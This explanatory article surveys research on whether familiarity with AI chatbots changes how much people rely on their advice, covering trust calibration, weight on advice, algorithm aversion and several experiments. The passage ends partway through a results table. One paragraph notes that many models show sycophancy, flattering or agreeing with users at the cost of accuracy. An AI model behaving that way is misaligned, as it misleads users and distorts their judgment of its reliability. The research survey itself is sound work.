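# Does familiarity make people rely more on AI chatbots' advice?

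## What familiarity and reliance mean, and why one might change the other

AI chatbots are programs that answer questions and carry out requests in ordinary language. They run on large language models, which learn from very large bodies of text to produce plausible replies. OpenAI's ChatGPT brought them to the general public in late 2022, and hundreds of millions of people now use one, many for advice about health, money, work or law. Psychologists and human–computer interaction researchers study whether people rely more on that advice as they become familiar with a chatbot, and whether the advice is good enough to justify that reliance. Most of their theory comes from earlier research on autopilots, factory controllers and statistical forecasts, where people also had to decide how much to rely on a machine that was usually right.

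A tenant might have used the same chatbot for a year, mostly for recipes, work emails and spreadsheet formulas, with few complaints. She then pastes in a clause from her lease and asks whether the landlord may keep her deposit if she moves out two months early. The chatbot replies that he may not, in the same fluent, friendly tone as always. She can call a tenants' association, reread the clause herself, or act on the answer by giving notice. Her year with the chatbot could make her more likely to give notice, since it has worked so far, or more likely to call the association, if she remembers when it gave her a spreadsheet function that did not exist.

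### Trust, reliance and calibration

*Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See whose definition much later work has adopted, describes trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Reliance is the behaviour of acting on advice or changing one's answer because of it. According to Lee and See, beliefs about a machine shape an attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to action if circumstances allow, which they often don't. The tenant may doubt the chatbot and still follow its advice, because the association is closed until Monday and she must give notice by Sunday. Or she may trust it and ring the association anyway, because the deposit is a month's pay.

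Regular users may report more trust in a chatbot on a questionnaire without acting on more of its answers. Some studies measure something between trust and action. In *Neither Replacement nor Panacea*, Figliè, Caputo and colleagues (2026) compared a chatbot with a dashboard for people who make decisions in industry. They asked about "intended reliance", a person's stated willingness to rely on the system for later decisions, and distinguished it from actual acceptance of advice.

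Over-reliance is reliance beyond what a system's accuracy warrants. In *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) include in the term both accepting wrong outputs and handing over decisions that people should have kept. Researchers agree less on how to measure it. Figliè and colleagues list three tests in use. The first compares the share of advice that people accept with the share that is right. The second checks whether people accept wrong suggestions more often than right ones. The third also considers what people would have answered alone, and checks whether bad advice turns their right answers wrong more often than good advice turns their wrong answers right.

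These tests can give different results for the same person. Suppose a chatbot gives 100 answers, 80 of them right. One user accepts 75 of the right answers and 15 of the wrong ones. That is 90 in all, more than the chatbot's accuracy warrants, though she accepts right answers at a higher rate (94%) than wrong ones (75%). Another user accepts only 52 answers, 40 right and 12 wrong, but he accepts wrong answers at a higher rate (60%) than right ones (50%). Judged by the total, she over-relies and he doesn't, but the result is reversed if they are judged by how well they tell right answers from wrong.

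Calibration is the match between how much a person relies on an adviser and how often the adviser is right. Lee and See define it for trust, and call trust that exceeds a machine's capabilities overtrust and trust that falls short distrust. They also ask how specific trust is, meaning whether it depends on the particular function in use. In the early studies of simulated plants, a fault in one automatic controller did not reduce operators' trust in similar, independent controllers. A chatbot gives people fewer cues for telling its functions apart, because its answers about recipes and leases appear in the same window and the same style. Ibrahim and colleagues warn that such versatility can create an illusion of universal competence. A tenant's trust in a chatbot could be about right for recipes but badly off for leases.

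Accepting a wrong answer is the most direct sign of over-reliance, but a person who never accepts one is probably checking too much. Lee and See report an argument that operators who check a reliable machine only occasionally may be behaving optimally, because monitoring also takes effort. If a chatbot is right 95 times in 100 on some kind of question, and its errors do little harm, then it is sensible to accept its answers without checking, even though five will be wrong. This doesn't apply to a question about the dose of a medicine, where an error could do serious harm. Growing reliance may reflect learning, complacency or both, and nobody can tell which without knowing how good the advice was.

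### Measuring how far advice moves people

The standard experiment is the judge-advisor system, which Sniezek and Buckley introduced in 1995. A participant, the judge, answers a question, hears advice, and answers again. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, ran one version with a photograph. Participants guessed the weight of the person in it, saw an estimate of 163 pounds, and guessed once more. The usual measure is weight on advice, the share of the distance between first answer and advice that the participant then travels:

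weight on advice = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

Someone who first guesses 143 pounds, is advised 163, and then answers 153 has moved 10 of the 20 pounds towards the advice, a weight of 0.5. A weight of 0 means ignoring the advice and 1 means adopting it fully. Logg and colleagues note that advice from one randomly chosen person generally deserves a weight of about 0.5, since averaging two people's guesses tends to reduce the error, yet people typically move only 30–35% of the way. People in these experiments therefore normally start by using advice too little, so a rise in the weight can be an improvement.

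Multiple-choice questions need a variant of the formula. In *Taking Advice from ChatGPT*, Zhang (2023) had 118 students spread their confidence over four options before and after seeing an answer from an OpenAI model. Advice that names one option amounts to giving it 100%, so the formula becomes (after − before) / (1 − before), where both terms are the student's confidence in the advised option. A student who moves from 30% to 65% has covered 35 of the 70 points available, which again gives 0.5. A student who moves from 90% to 95% also scores 0.5, despite already planning to pick that option. Confidence in the advised option fell on about 6% of questions, and Zhang replaced those negative values with zero. This common practice hides cases in which advice makes people less confident in the advised option.

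The design also makes everyone answer before they see the advice, but the tenant asked about her deposit because she had no answer. If the main effect of long use is that people stop trying to answer questions themselves before asking, a judge-advisor experiment won't detect it, because the experiment requires everyone to do so.

### Five things called familiarity

System familiarity is having used this chatbot, or ones like it, before. Surveys usually measure it by asking how often or for how long. A track record is what the user has seen of how often the adviser was right. People can use a chatbot for a long time without seeing much of its track record. The tenant, for example, has used one for a year but has not seen how often it is right about leases. Ease with the chat form often comes from using other services, so people who have messaged friends and customer service for years can feel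 at home with a chatbot on the first day. General knowledge of AI, such as knowing that language models sometimes invent sources, can come from reading a newspaper.

Older comparisons of "familiar" and "unfamiliar" users tend not to separate these. Lee and See cite a 1996 study by Riley in which pilots, who were accustomed to automation, trusted and relied on it more than students did. But the students also had more confidence in their own ability. The difference could come from hours of use, training, the culture of a profession that flies with autopilots, or that self-confidence. Zhang's experiment separates more of these factors by recording past chatbot use with a questionnaire and modeling each student's changing belief in the adviser from the advice they have seen so far.

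Familiarity with the topic is a fifth kind, and it should lower reliance, because people weigh their confidence in the adviser against their confidence in themselves. Lee and See describe a study of a car navigation aid in which the system's errors reduced trust and reliance more among drivers in a city they knew than among drivers in an unfamiliar one. Zhang's students gave more weight to advice on subjects that made them uncomfortable. A housing lawyer with the same year of chatbot use would read the reply about the deposit differently from the tenant. Any comparison of frequent and occasional users has to account for topic knowledge, since the two groups may differ in what they know, and people may well ask chatbots about the topics they know least.

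### Why reliance might grow

Experience plays a large part in theories of trust in automation. Hoff and Bashir's model, summarised in *To Trust or Not To Trust* (Gupta, Basu and colleagues, 2022), divides trust into three layers. Dispositional trust is a person's general tendency to trust machines, situational trust depends on the context, and learned trust comes from past experience with the system. A year of use mainly affects learned trust.

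Lee and See describe the growth of trust as a loop. People mostly have to rely on a machine before they can see how it behaves. Good results raise their trust, which leads them to use the machine more. But people may also watch a trusted machine less closely, so their trust can keep growing despite occasional faults. In experiments that Lee and See review, people who oversaw very reliable automation while juggling other tasks were poor at detecting its failures, whereas people with no other tasks caught almost all of them. Highly experienced pilots showed the same pattern. Ten minutes of doing the monitoring task by hand improved detection afterwards. *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk* describes automation bias, a related concept, as deferring to a system's output even when contradictory evidence is available.

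Saving effort could make people rely more on a chatbot without changing how much they trust it. Ibrahim and colleagues list saving time and reducing workload among the reasons people rely on a system. Figliè and colleagues found that their chatbot reduced perceived mental workload overall compared with the dashboard, although the advantage shrank as tasks became more complex. People may get into the habit of asking a chatbot if it takes ten seconds and working out the answer themselves takes ten minutes. Older research similarly found that past use carries over. Lee and See describe trust and reliance as having inertia, meaning that earlier levels affect later ones, and an equation built on that idea accounted for 60–86% of the variance in how operators used a simulated plant's automation.

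Repeated contact may also make people like a thing more, which psychologists call the mere-exposure effect. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) cites decades of research on human communication showing that people find likeable sources more persuasive. People who use a chatbot repeatedly may therefore come to like it and act on its advice, about a lease for example, but this is a guess until someone tests the whole sequence.

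People also respond socially to computers, even when the social signals are thin. In work that Lee and See cite, software that used phrases such as "You should definitely do this" appealed to dominant users, while more tentative wording appealed to submissive ones. Chatbots give much richer signals, such as asking follow-up questions, expressing sympathy and sounding like experts, and Ibrahim and colleagues argue that users may mistake this polish for reliability. Many models also show sycophancy, a tendency to agree with or flatter the user even when this makes their answers less accurate. Sycophancy may distort users' view of a chatbot's track record, because a user who treats agreement as evidence that the chatbot is right will count some wrong answers as successes.

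People can also gain confidence in a tool from other people's use of it, even if they have never used it themselves. Logg and colleagues suggest that most people are comfortable with weather forecasts from computer models because so many people have used them for decades. Lee and See report an experiment on warning systems in which false alarms slowed people's responses, but gossip that understated the false-alarm rate cancelled this effect. The tenant has a year of her own experience with the chatbot, and her colleagues all use it too.

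### Why reliance might shrink

The best-known reason to expect familiarity to reduce reliance is algorithm aversion. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) asked participants to act as university admissions officers and predict how well MBA students had done. A statistical model made the same predictions. Some participants first went through 15 forecasts made by the model, by themselves or by both, and saw the true result after each one. Others saw no forecasts. All participants then chose whether to have their bonus depend on the model's forecasts or their own. Those who had seen the model's forecasts were less likely to choose the model. Their average confidence in it was about 2.5 on a five-point scale, compared with about 3.0 among those who had seen no forecasts.

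Human forecasts had 15–29% more error than the model's in the admissions task and 90–97% more in a second task, about airline passengers. Across the five studies, 83% of the participants who saw both perform saw the model do better, but as a group they still chose it less often than people who had never seen it perform. Dietvorst and colleagues argue that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a person after seeing both make the same mistake. For example, drivers may become reluctant to use a GPS after it picks a slow route, even though they shrug off picking the same route themselves.

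Logg and colleagues found a seemingly opposite effect, which they named algorithm appreciation. All their participants saw the same estimate of 163 pounds, but gave it a weight of 0.45 if they believed it came from an algorithm and 0.30 if they believed it came from other people. The two findings can be reconciled. As Logg and colleagues observe, participants in Dietvorst's studies who had not seen the model perform chose it more often than the human forecaster. People seem to start with a good opinion of algorithms and lower it when they see errors. For chatbots, then, much depends on whether users see the errors. The tenant may never learn what her lease allowed, whereas Dietvorst's participants learned the true result after every forecast.

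Experience could also teach people where a chatbot fails. This would change when they rely on it, though their overall reliance could go either way. A user who has learned that a chatbot is weak on local housing law and strong on spreadsheets might rely on it less for the first and more for the second. Lee and See report that people will use faulty automation if they know about the fault beforehand, and that a small fault with unpredictable results damages trust more than a large, constant one. Jones and colleagues contrast the hopeful possibility that repeated contact lets people adapt to an assistant's accuracy with a gloomier one, in which its agreeableness and confident tone lead people to rely on it regardless of its accuracy.

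### A worked example of learning from use

A simple model shows how experience can either raise or lower trust. In *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, Guo and Yang (2020) represent trust as a Beta distribution, a curve over the values from 0 to 1 with two parameters, α and β. Each success adds to α and each failure adds to β. Predicted trust is the mean, α / (α + β), so successes raise it and failures lower it. The starting values reflect what the person brings to the interaction, which *Predicting Trust Dynamics Type Using Seven Personal Characteristics* (2024) interprets as earlier good and bad experiences with automation in general.

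A user might start with a Beta(3,1) prior, as if three earlier experiences had been good and one bad. The mean is 3/4, so the user expects a chatbot to be right 75% of the time. The user then sees ten answers, six of them right, and each answer counts as one more experience.

| What the user learns | Counted as right | Counted as wrong | New estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The correct answer every time | 6 | 4 | 9/14 = 64% |
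| One error; the other three pass as right | 9 | 1 | 12/14 = 86% |
| One error; every other answer stays uncounted | 0 | 1 | 3/5 = 60% |

With feedback, meaning that the user learns the correct answer from another source after deciding, the user's estimate of the chatbot's accuracy falls towards the true 60%. A user who notices one error in four becomes more confident than at the start, even though the chatbot was wrong four times in ten. As the last row shows, this rise depends on counting an answer as a success when the user knows of no error in it. A more careful user would leave such answers out of the count.

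Without feedback, a user who counts unnoticed errors as correct answers will overestimate the chatbot's accuracy, and more experience does not correct this. If r is the chatbot's accuracy and d is the share of its errors that the user notices, the user's estimate drifts towards 1 − d(1 − r). With r at 60% and d at 25%, that is 90%. After 100 answers at these rates, the user with feedback estimates the accuracy at 61% and the user without it estimates 89%, so the gap between them has widened with use.

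People usually give failures more weight than successes, which works against the effect of unseen errors. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021) summarises earlier findings that failures of automation move trust much more than successes do, and Guo and Yang give failures a separate, usually larger, weight. If each noticed failure counts double, the user with feedback ends the ten answers at 9/18, or 50%, which is now too low. The user who misses three of the four errors ends at 12/15, or 80%, which is still far too high. Each noticed error would have to count six times as much as a success to bring that user back to 60% in the long run. Algorithm aversion can therefore lower trust while unseen errors raise it, and the net effect depends on how many errors the user notices.

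Guo and Yang fitted their model to 39 people who each worked through 100 trials with four simulated drones that were right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time. It predicted reported trust more closely than earlier models did. Some people updated their trust much as a rational person would under the model, some swung back and forth, and some stayed distrustful. The model assumes that users can observe how the machine performed. In Guo and Yang's example, a home robot reminds an elderly person of a medical appointment that the doctor has since moved, and the error becomes obvious when the person arrives. Many questions that people ask chatbots bring no such feedback, and Jones and colleagues tested whether users can still detect a bad adviser from its answers alone.

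### What each account predicts

| Account | Expected change with use | Evidence that would count for it |
|---|---|---|
| Learned trust, errors visible | Reliance moves towards the chatbot's real accuracy | Users of good and bad chatbots drift apart |
| Learned trust, errors unseen | Reliance rises whatever the accuracy | Long-time users check less and accept more wrong answers |
| Saved effort and habit | Reliance rises while stated trust stays flat | The rise is largest for tedious or hurried tasks |
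| Liking and social response | Reliance rises with contact and warmth | Identical advice moves people more in a warm conversation |
| Endorsement by others | Reliance rises even among newcomers | Reliance follows how common use is, more than personal hours |
| Algorithm aversion | Reliance starts high and drops after a visible error | The drop exceeds the one after a person's identical error |
| Knowledge of typical failures | Reliance falls on weak topics and holds or rises on strong ones | Experienced users tell right answers from wrong ones better |

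Several of these accounts predict that frequent users will rely on chatbots more, so that finding alone does little to show which account is right. In Lee and See's loop, the effect also runs the other way, because people who already trust a machine use it more. A survey could therefore find that daily users report more reliance than occasional ones even if using chatbots had changed nobody. To tell whether use increases reliance, researchers need experiments that assign people to use a chatbot, or that give them advisers of known accuracy, and then follow the same people over time. To separate over-reliance from justified reliance, they also need questions on which they know when the chatbot is wrong.

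## Experiments comparing people who have and have not used chatbots

In April 2023, about five months after ChatGPT's release, some students already used chatbots for coursework and others had never tried one. Zhang's experiment that month can be used to test whether past users give a chatbot's advice more weight, although that wasn't its main purpose. The 118 participants were undergraduates at the University of California, Berkeley, mostly third- and fourth-year business majors. Together they answered 2,828 multiple-choice questions in 25 subjects, from elementary mathematics to US foreign policy.

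Each student answered at least 20 questions and could answer up to 40. After seeing the adviser's answer and adjusting their confidence, they learned the correct answer and how many points they had earned. The points counted towards cash prizes, and the scoring rule penalized confident mistakes heavily. All the advice came from GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model closely related to the one behind ChatGPT. However, 56 students read that it came from an "AI chatbot" and the other 62 read that it came from an "expert". Zhang had predicted that the chatbot label would lead students to give the advice more weight, but it made no detectable difference.

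### Past use and weight on advice

At the end, the students answered up to four questions about AI chatbots: whether they had heard of them, used one, used one for coursework, and used one to answer multiple-choice questions. Each yes added one point to a usage score. When the advice was labeled as coming from a chatbot, each additional point was associated with 5.0 percentage points more weight on the advice (95% confidence interval 0.0 to 9.9). This is a small difference. For a student who starts with 25% confidence in every option, increasing the weight from 0.35 to 0.40 raises final confidence in the advised answer from 51% to 55%.

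This result is uncertain. Zhang had registered the analyses of label and topic familiarity in advance but added past use afterwards, and testing several extra variables will sometimes turn up a link by chance. The interval also touches zero. Under the expert label, the increase was only about 1.7 points per step, which could easily be chance. The increases under the two labels differed by 3.3 points, with a standard error of 3.6, so the experiment can't show that past use matters only when people know they are hearing from a chatbot, or even that the two labels differ.

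The four steps were also unequal. When advice carried the chatbot label, students who had used a chatbot gave it 14.9 points more weight than those who had not. With both labels combined, the estimated weight rose by about 11 points between students who had only heard of chatbots and those who had used one, then stayed roughly level as students reported more kinds of use. First use therefore seems to matter more than further use, if use matters at all. However, only about 17% of the answers came from students who had never used a chatbot, or some 20 people. Perhaps half of them saw the chatbot label, so the 14.9-point difference depends heavily on about ten students.

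Topic familiarity had a clearer effect, and Zhang had planned to test it. Students gave advice 6.1 points more weight (interval 2.2 to 10.1) in subjects they felt uncomfortable with than in those they felt comfortable with. This was sensible, because before seeing any advice they got 38% of questions right in the uncomfortable subjects and 46% in the comfortable ones.

### Whether the extra weight was deserved

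Zhang's students mostly relied on the advice too little. They were right 42% of the time on their own and 57% with advice. The adviser was right 64% of the time, so they would have done better by always accepting its answer. When the advice was labelled as coming from a chatbot, they gave it an average weight of 0.37, while a weight of 0.61 would have earned the best score. If past chatbot use did raise students' reliance, it moved them toward that best weight.

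Some over-reliance does not show up in the averages. Students underestimated the adviser in 10 subjects, mainly in the social sciences and history, but overestimated it in elementary mathematics. The estimate for past use also combines correct and incorrect advice, so past users may have accepted more of both.

*The Impact of ChatGPT on Reliance on AI Advice* (Kaur, 2023), a master's thesis from the same spring, looked at wrong advice separately. Kaur recruited 455 people, mostly through social media, of whom 23% had never used ChatGPT. They answered four questions from the GMAT, a business-school entrance test, and could ask for help from either ChatGPT or a human instructor. Both advisers gave the same answers, two right and two wrong. Kaur measured familiarity by how long and how often people had used ChatGPT. People who were more familiar with ChatGPT trusted it more, but familiarity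 did not predict over-reliance (the estimate was slightly negative, p = 0.20) or under-reliance.

Familiar users in Kaur's sample also scored higher on "appropriate reliance" and noticed more of ChatGPT's errors. The reliance score is hard to interpret because people earned points for asking the adviser for help, not only for accepting right answers and rejecting wrong ones, so frequent users could score higher by asking more often. The result on errors seems to come from only 30 or 40 people, judging by its statistics. The null result for over-reliance is also weak evidence, since two wrong answers per person are too few to reveal a modest difference. Still, trust rose with familiarity in this sample, while over-reliance did not detectably increase.

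### A curve instead of a line

Horowitz and Kahn (2023) proposed in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* that people who knew nothing about AI would be wary of it, people with a little background would rely on it too much, and people with a lot of background would know when to question it. Those with a little background would resemble beginners in other fields, who often gain confidence faster than skill.

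A preregistered experiment tested this with 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and Japan. Participants had to tell whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's. They did five practice rounds with feedback, then ten harder rounds in which they had 7 or 10 seconds to look at a partly or fully obscured aircraft. In most of these rounds, after answering, they saw a recommendation from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, described as either extensively tested or still in testing. They could keep their answer or switch.

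Horowitz and Kahn scored each person's AI background from 0 to 1. Familiarity (whether people had heard or read about AI) made up two fifths of the score, experience with programming and using AI applications another two fifths, and knowledge the last fifth. The knowledge test was two hard quiz questions, and only 25 people got full marks on both. When the advice came from an algorithm, the predicted rate of switching was 20% for people with the lowest background, rose to a peak of 25%, and fell to 16% at the top of the scale. Each component gave a similar curve. The largest rise was for familiarity, from 19% to 29%, before the rate fell to 22%.

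An analysis that fits only a straight line can miss such a pattern. Suppose equal numbers of people with low, medium and high background switch in 20%, 25% and 20% of rounds. The best straight line through those figures is flat, so a researcher would conclude that background makes no difference. A sample that covers only part of the range can also mislead, because reliance would rise with experience between novices and beginners but fall between beginners and experts. Zhang's students had used chatbots for a few months at most, so they probably belong near the lower end of the range.

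Horowitz and Kahn allowed for a bend by including the square of the background score in their model:

log-odds of switching = constant + 1.29 × background − 1.55 × background²

Log-odds are a way of expressing a probability, and they rise and fall with it. The squared term is negative and grows faster than the other, so the curve eventually turns down. It peaks at a score of 1.29 / (2 × 1.55), or about 0.42. Three quarters of participants scored below about 0.31, so most were on the rising side, and the falling side depends on far fewer people. The 16% appears to be an extrapolation, because the formula gives that figure at a score of 1 and nobody scored above 0.9. At 0.86, the highest score in the summary statistics, the formula gives about 19%, close to where the curve began. The rise is therefore better supported than a fall below the starting level, although the simple averages, without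 any model, also turned down after the middle of the range.

In this experiment, switching was close to over-reliance, because the question had only two possible answers and the recommendations were right half the time, at random. Participants could not have known from the description of the advice that it was no better than a coin toss. Unlike in Zhang's experiment, relying on the advice more would not have improved scores on average. People with more AI background seemed to choose better when to switch. Among those who had done poorly during practice, the share of consequential switches that corrected a mistake, rather than spoiling a right answer, rose from about 50% to nearly 70% as background increased.

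The curve may not apply to chatbots, for several reasons. Participants saw one recommendation about one image and couldn't ask why it was made. They hadn't chosen to consult the algorithm and had never used it before. Their background score could include programming or reading the news, neither of which is equivalent to a year of asking a chatbot everyday questions about things like recipes and leases. Military identification may also make people think of fatal errors, which they rarely do when asking for help with a spreadsheet. Horowitz and Kahn recommend comparing military and non-military tasks directly.

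### Using AI and understanding it

The background score combines using AI with knowing about it, but these may affect reliance differently. In *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity*, Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025) studied AI literacy, which they define as objective knowledge of how AI works and where it is used. In seven studies, they mostly found that people who knew less about AI wanted to use it more, although most people they polled expected the opposite.

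In one study, 234 undergraduates took a 25-question quiz about AI and said how much they would use a chatbot for four writing assignments, from not at all to submitting its text unchanged. Students with lower scores were willing to leave more of the work to it. In another study, of 401 online participants, those who scored lower on a different quiz reported using AI tools more often over the previous six months. Tully and colleagues attribute the link to a sense of magic that people who understand less about AI feel when it does something that seems to need human qualities, such as telling a funny story. People with lower scores were more willing to use AI even though they rated it as less capable and feared it more.

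In the last study, the direction of the relationship depended on the task. Tully and colleagues asked 1,006 people whether they would prefer a human or an AI for ten tasks. People with lower AI literacy were more open to AI for tasks that seem to need human qualities, such as writing an opinion piece, while people with higher AI literacy were more open to it for tasks such as checking facts. Advice about a lease could belong in either group, since it involves both looking up rules and judging a person's situation.

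This evidence concerns willingness to use AI, which is not the same as accepting its answers. Someone may ask a chatbot for a first draft and then check every line. The link between AI literacy and willingness is also disputed. Another consumer study, *A double-edged impact of AI literacy*, found that people with higher literacy were more willing to use AI. Tully and colleagues measured literacy but didn't try to change it, because teaching people about AI takes longer than a short experiment allows. They therefore can't show that learning about AI makes people less willing to use it.

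An experiment with a real chatbot shows that using chatbots and knowing about them can have opposing effects. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 adults six difficult factual questions and a chatbot that answered three correctly and three incorrectly. Participants could check its answers on any website, and a browser extension recorded which sites they visited. More frequent chatbot users reported more trust in chatbots (a correlation of 0.33) and more familiarity with AI and chatbot concepts (0.41), which the researchers call chatbot literacy.

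Trust and literacy had opposite effects when the chatbot was wrong. A person one standard deviation higher in trust had about twice the odds of agreeing with a wrong answer, while a person one standard deviation higher in literacy had about 50% higher odds of finding the right answer despite the chatbot's advice. Trust also made people more likely to accept right answers, so it neither helped nor harmed accuracy over all six questions. Frequent users tend to have more trust, which makes them easier to mislead, and more literacy, which protects them. Yazan and colleagues left frequency of use out of their models because it was correlated with both traits, so its net effect remains unknown. They also measured trust after the task, when some participants may already have noticed the chatbot's mistakes.

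In the same experiment, people who felt more familiar with a topic were more likely to agree with a wrong answer about it, which is the opposite of what the theory predicts and of what Zhang found. The timing of the familiarity question may explain this, because reading a plausible explanation can make a topic feel familiar. Zhang asked about familiarity before any advice appeared, whereas Yazan and colleagues asked after each question, when participants had already read the chatbot's confident answer.

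The studies may conflict partly because they measured literacy differently. Frequent users rated their own understanding highly in Yazan and colleagues' study but did worse on Tully and colleagues' quiz. People who use a chatbot every day may feel that they understand it without knowing much about how it works. But that can't be the whole explanation, because Kaur tested people on ChatGPT's limitations, and people familiar with it did slightly better.

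*Four Types of LLM Reliance and Their Predictors Among Undergraduate Writers* (2026), a study of 375 students, also separates exposure to AI from AI literacy. Literacy predicted how much students relied on language models for writing only until the analysis included prior exposure, which was the strongest predictor. Literacy still predicted how they relied on the models, with more literate students more likely to belong to a group the study calls strategic. But the students reported their own reliance, and because relying on chatbots for essays also increases exposure to them, the link doesn't show which came first.

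### Who becomes a user

None of these studies assigned people to become chatbot users. The users had chosen to use chatbots, and their reasons may also explain why they follow the advice. This self-selection can produce a gap as large as Zhang's even if using a chatbot doesn't make anyone more likely to follow its advice.

In a hypothetical group of 100 students, 60 trust technology and give a chatbot's advice a weight of 0.45, while the other 40 are wary and give it 0.15. Using a chatbot doesn't change either weight, but 90% of the trusting students have tried one, compared with 50% of the wary students.

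| | Trusting students | Wary students | Average weight on advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Have used a chatbot | 54 | 20 | 0.37 |
| Have never used one | 6 | 20 | 0.22 |

Users give the advice 15 points more weight, almost exactly the difference Zhang found, because more of them were trusting to begin with. Zhang's statistical model gave each student a personal baseline to account for similarities among that student's answers. But the model can't separate the effect of having used chatbots on that baseline from the effect of a student's existing inclination to trust them.

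If past users simply followed any advice more readily, they should also have given more weight to the "expert". The increase was smaller under that label, but this is only weak evidence against that explanation because the two labels did not differ reliably. It also doesn't rule out a more specific kind of selection, in which students who already thought well of AI tried ChatGPT first and then trusted advice labelled as coming from a chatbot.

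Selection can also happen after people start using a chatbot. Those who catch it in a serious error may stop, leaving long-term users who have had better luck or noticed fewer mistakes. These users would rely on it more than newcomers even if nobody's reliance had grown. Selection can also hide an effect of experience. If people who doubt their own knowledge use chatbots most, that doubt may make them rely heavily on advice even as they learn from experience to be more careful.

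Comparing chatbot users with people who have never used one has become harder. All but one of Zhang's students had heard of AI chatbots by April 2023, and roughly five in six had used one. In the 2026 experiment by Yazan and colleagues, more than half of the participants, whose average age was 46, used chatbots at least once a day. A student who has never tried a chatbot is now unusual, and may have avoided them on principle or have little interest in computers. Such students differ from their classmates in many ways besides experience.

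The problem is worse when few participants have never used a chatbot. With 200 students split evenly between users and never-users, an experiment can estimate the gap between the groups fairly well. If only five of the 200 have never used one, the margin of error is more than three times as wide. Researchers can compare heavy users with light ones instead, but that is a different question. If most of the change comes with first use, as Zhang's data suggest, this comparison would miss it.

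Researchers can avoid self-selection by randomly assigning who gets a chatbot's help, at least for one session. Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch (2025), in *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, asked people to plan events such as a camping trip or a staff retreat. In the second of two experiments, they randomly assigned 300 people to receive an AI-written plan or no advice. Those who received the plan became more confident in the AI and in themselves. Because the assignment was random, earlier attitudes can't explain the difference.

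The experiment by Colombatto and colleagues is direct evidence that even brief exposure can raise confidence in a chatbot, though it does not show that people then accept more of its advice later. The confidence was not fully deserved, because the researchers had removed an important step from every AI-written plan. People who relied on the advice wrote more detailed plans but often failed to notice the omission.

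## Experiments comparing chat with other ways of presenting advice

Researchers can also use random assignment to test whether the conversational form itself affects how much people rely on advice. They vary how people receive the advice and try to keep its content the same. The tenant, for example, could get the same answer about her deposit from a chatbot, a web form or a page of search results. If she is more willing to act on it when it comes in a chat, then people may come to rely on AI more because more of its advice now reaches them that way, even if they have learned nothing from using it.

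### One housing search, by chat and by web form

Gupta and colleagues recruited 240 people online and asked each to play a student looking for a home in Delft, in the Netherlands. Everyone did an easy search with three requirements, such as a maximum rent or a nearby supermarket, and a hard search with five. Only one home on the list met all the requirements. Half the participants entered the requirements in a web form, and the other half gave them to a chatbot by typing or clicking suggested replies. The system then recommended one home, which participants could submit right away or first compare with the full list.

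The recommender was accurate for half of each group and always picked a wrong home at random for the rest. The chatbot was scripted and predated today's language models. It picked the requirements out of people's messages and replied from a limited set of responses. After each search, participants answered 26 questions about the system on a scale from 1 to 5, and the average of their answers was the trust score.

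| | Chat, accurate | Web form, accurate | Chat, inaccurate | Web form, inaccurate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust score | 3.87 | 2.35 | 3.45 | 2.37 |
| Looked at the full list | 38% | 72% | 65% | 86% |
| Submitted the right home | 65% | 63% | 42% | 53% |
| Average time in minutes | 3.5 | 4.6 | 3.9 | 5.3 |

Chat raised the trust score by more than a point, whether the recommendations were right or wrong. But the score came from a broad questionnaire about the quality of recommender systems, including aspects such as ease of use. Gupta and colleagues calculated a separate satisfaction score from some of the same questions, and it followed almost the same pattern. Web users also gave nearly identical trust scores to an accurate system and one that was always wrong, which would be strange if the score mainly measured trust in the recommendations. Part of the gap between chat and the web form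 may just mean that people disliked the form.

With an accurate system, chat users looked at the full list much less often than web users and did just as well. The inaccurate system never recommended the right home, so anyone who skipped the list submitted a wrong one. Users skipped it in 35% of chat searches and 14% of web searches. In both groups, a little over 60% of those who looked at the list found the right home, so chat users seem to have done worse because they checked less. The difference in checking is too large to put down to chance, but the difference in success (42% for chat against 53% for web) could be due to chance.

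### What the trust questionnaires measured

An earlier set of experiments also found more trust in chat, and one of them tested the chat format separately from friendliness. In *Conversational robo advisors as surrogates of trust*, Hildebrand and Bergner (2020) studied robo-advisers, automated services that ask about people's finances and attitude to risk and then recommend investments. In their first study, 307 private investors answered the same questions in one of three ways. Those who filled in a static form rated their trust in the adviser at 3.27 out of 7 on average. The average was 3.90 for those who answered in a plain chat, and 4.37 for those whose chat included emoticons and short acknowledgements such as "Great, thanks!"

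Taking turns therefore added about 0.6 points by itself, and the friendlier tone added nearly 0.5 more. However, Hildebrand and Bergner measured affective trust, the emotional side of trust. One of their three items was whether the system "displayed a warm and caring attitude toward me". An investor could agree with that and still doubt the adviser's skill at choosing investments.

When researchers asked more directly about competence, the advantage of chat disappeared. In *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025), 306 people judged loan applications with help from an AI. Some could explore the reasons for its advice on a dashboard, others in a chat. The trust questionnaire covered the system's reliability, how understandable and predictable it was, and trust in general. Chat users did not differ reliably from dashboard users on any of these. The group whose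 chat ran on a language model reported slightly less trust than the dashboard group, but that difference could easily be chance.

### Accepting advice that is wrong

The same loan experiment gave different results on reliance. Each participant judged ten applicants, first alone and then after seeing the AI's prediction, which was right 70% of the time. One group saw only the prediction. The others could also explore explanations, such as which details had counted most or what change would have reversed the prediction. The dashboard showed these explanations under tabs. In the scripted chat, participants clicked on questions, while in the language-model chat they could type their own and GPT-4 put the explanations into words. The AI's predictions did not depend on the interface.

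To separate good reliance from bad, He and colleagues looked at cases where the participant and the AI initially disagreed. They calculated how often participants switched to the AI's answer when it was right, and how often participants kept their own answer when the AI was wrong.

| | Prediction only | Dashboard | Scripted chat | Language-model chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switched when the AI was right | 35% | 50% | 60% | 48% |
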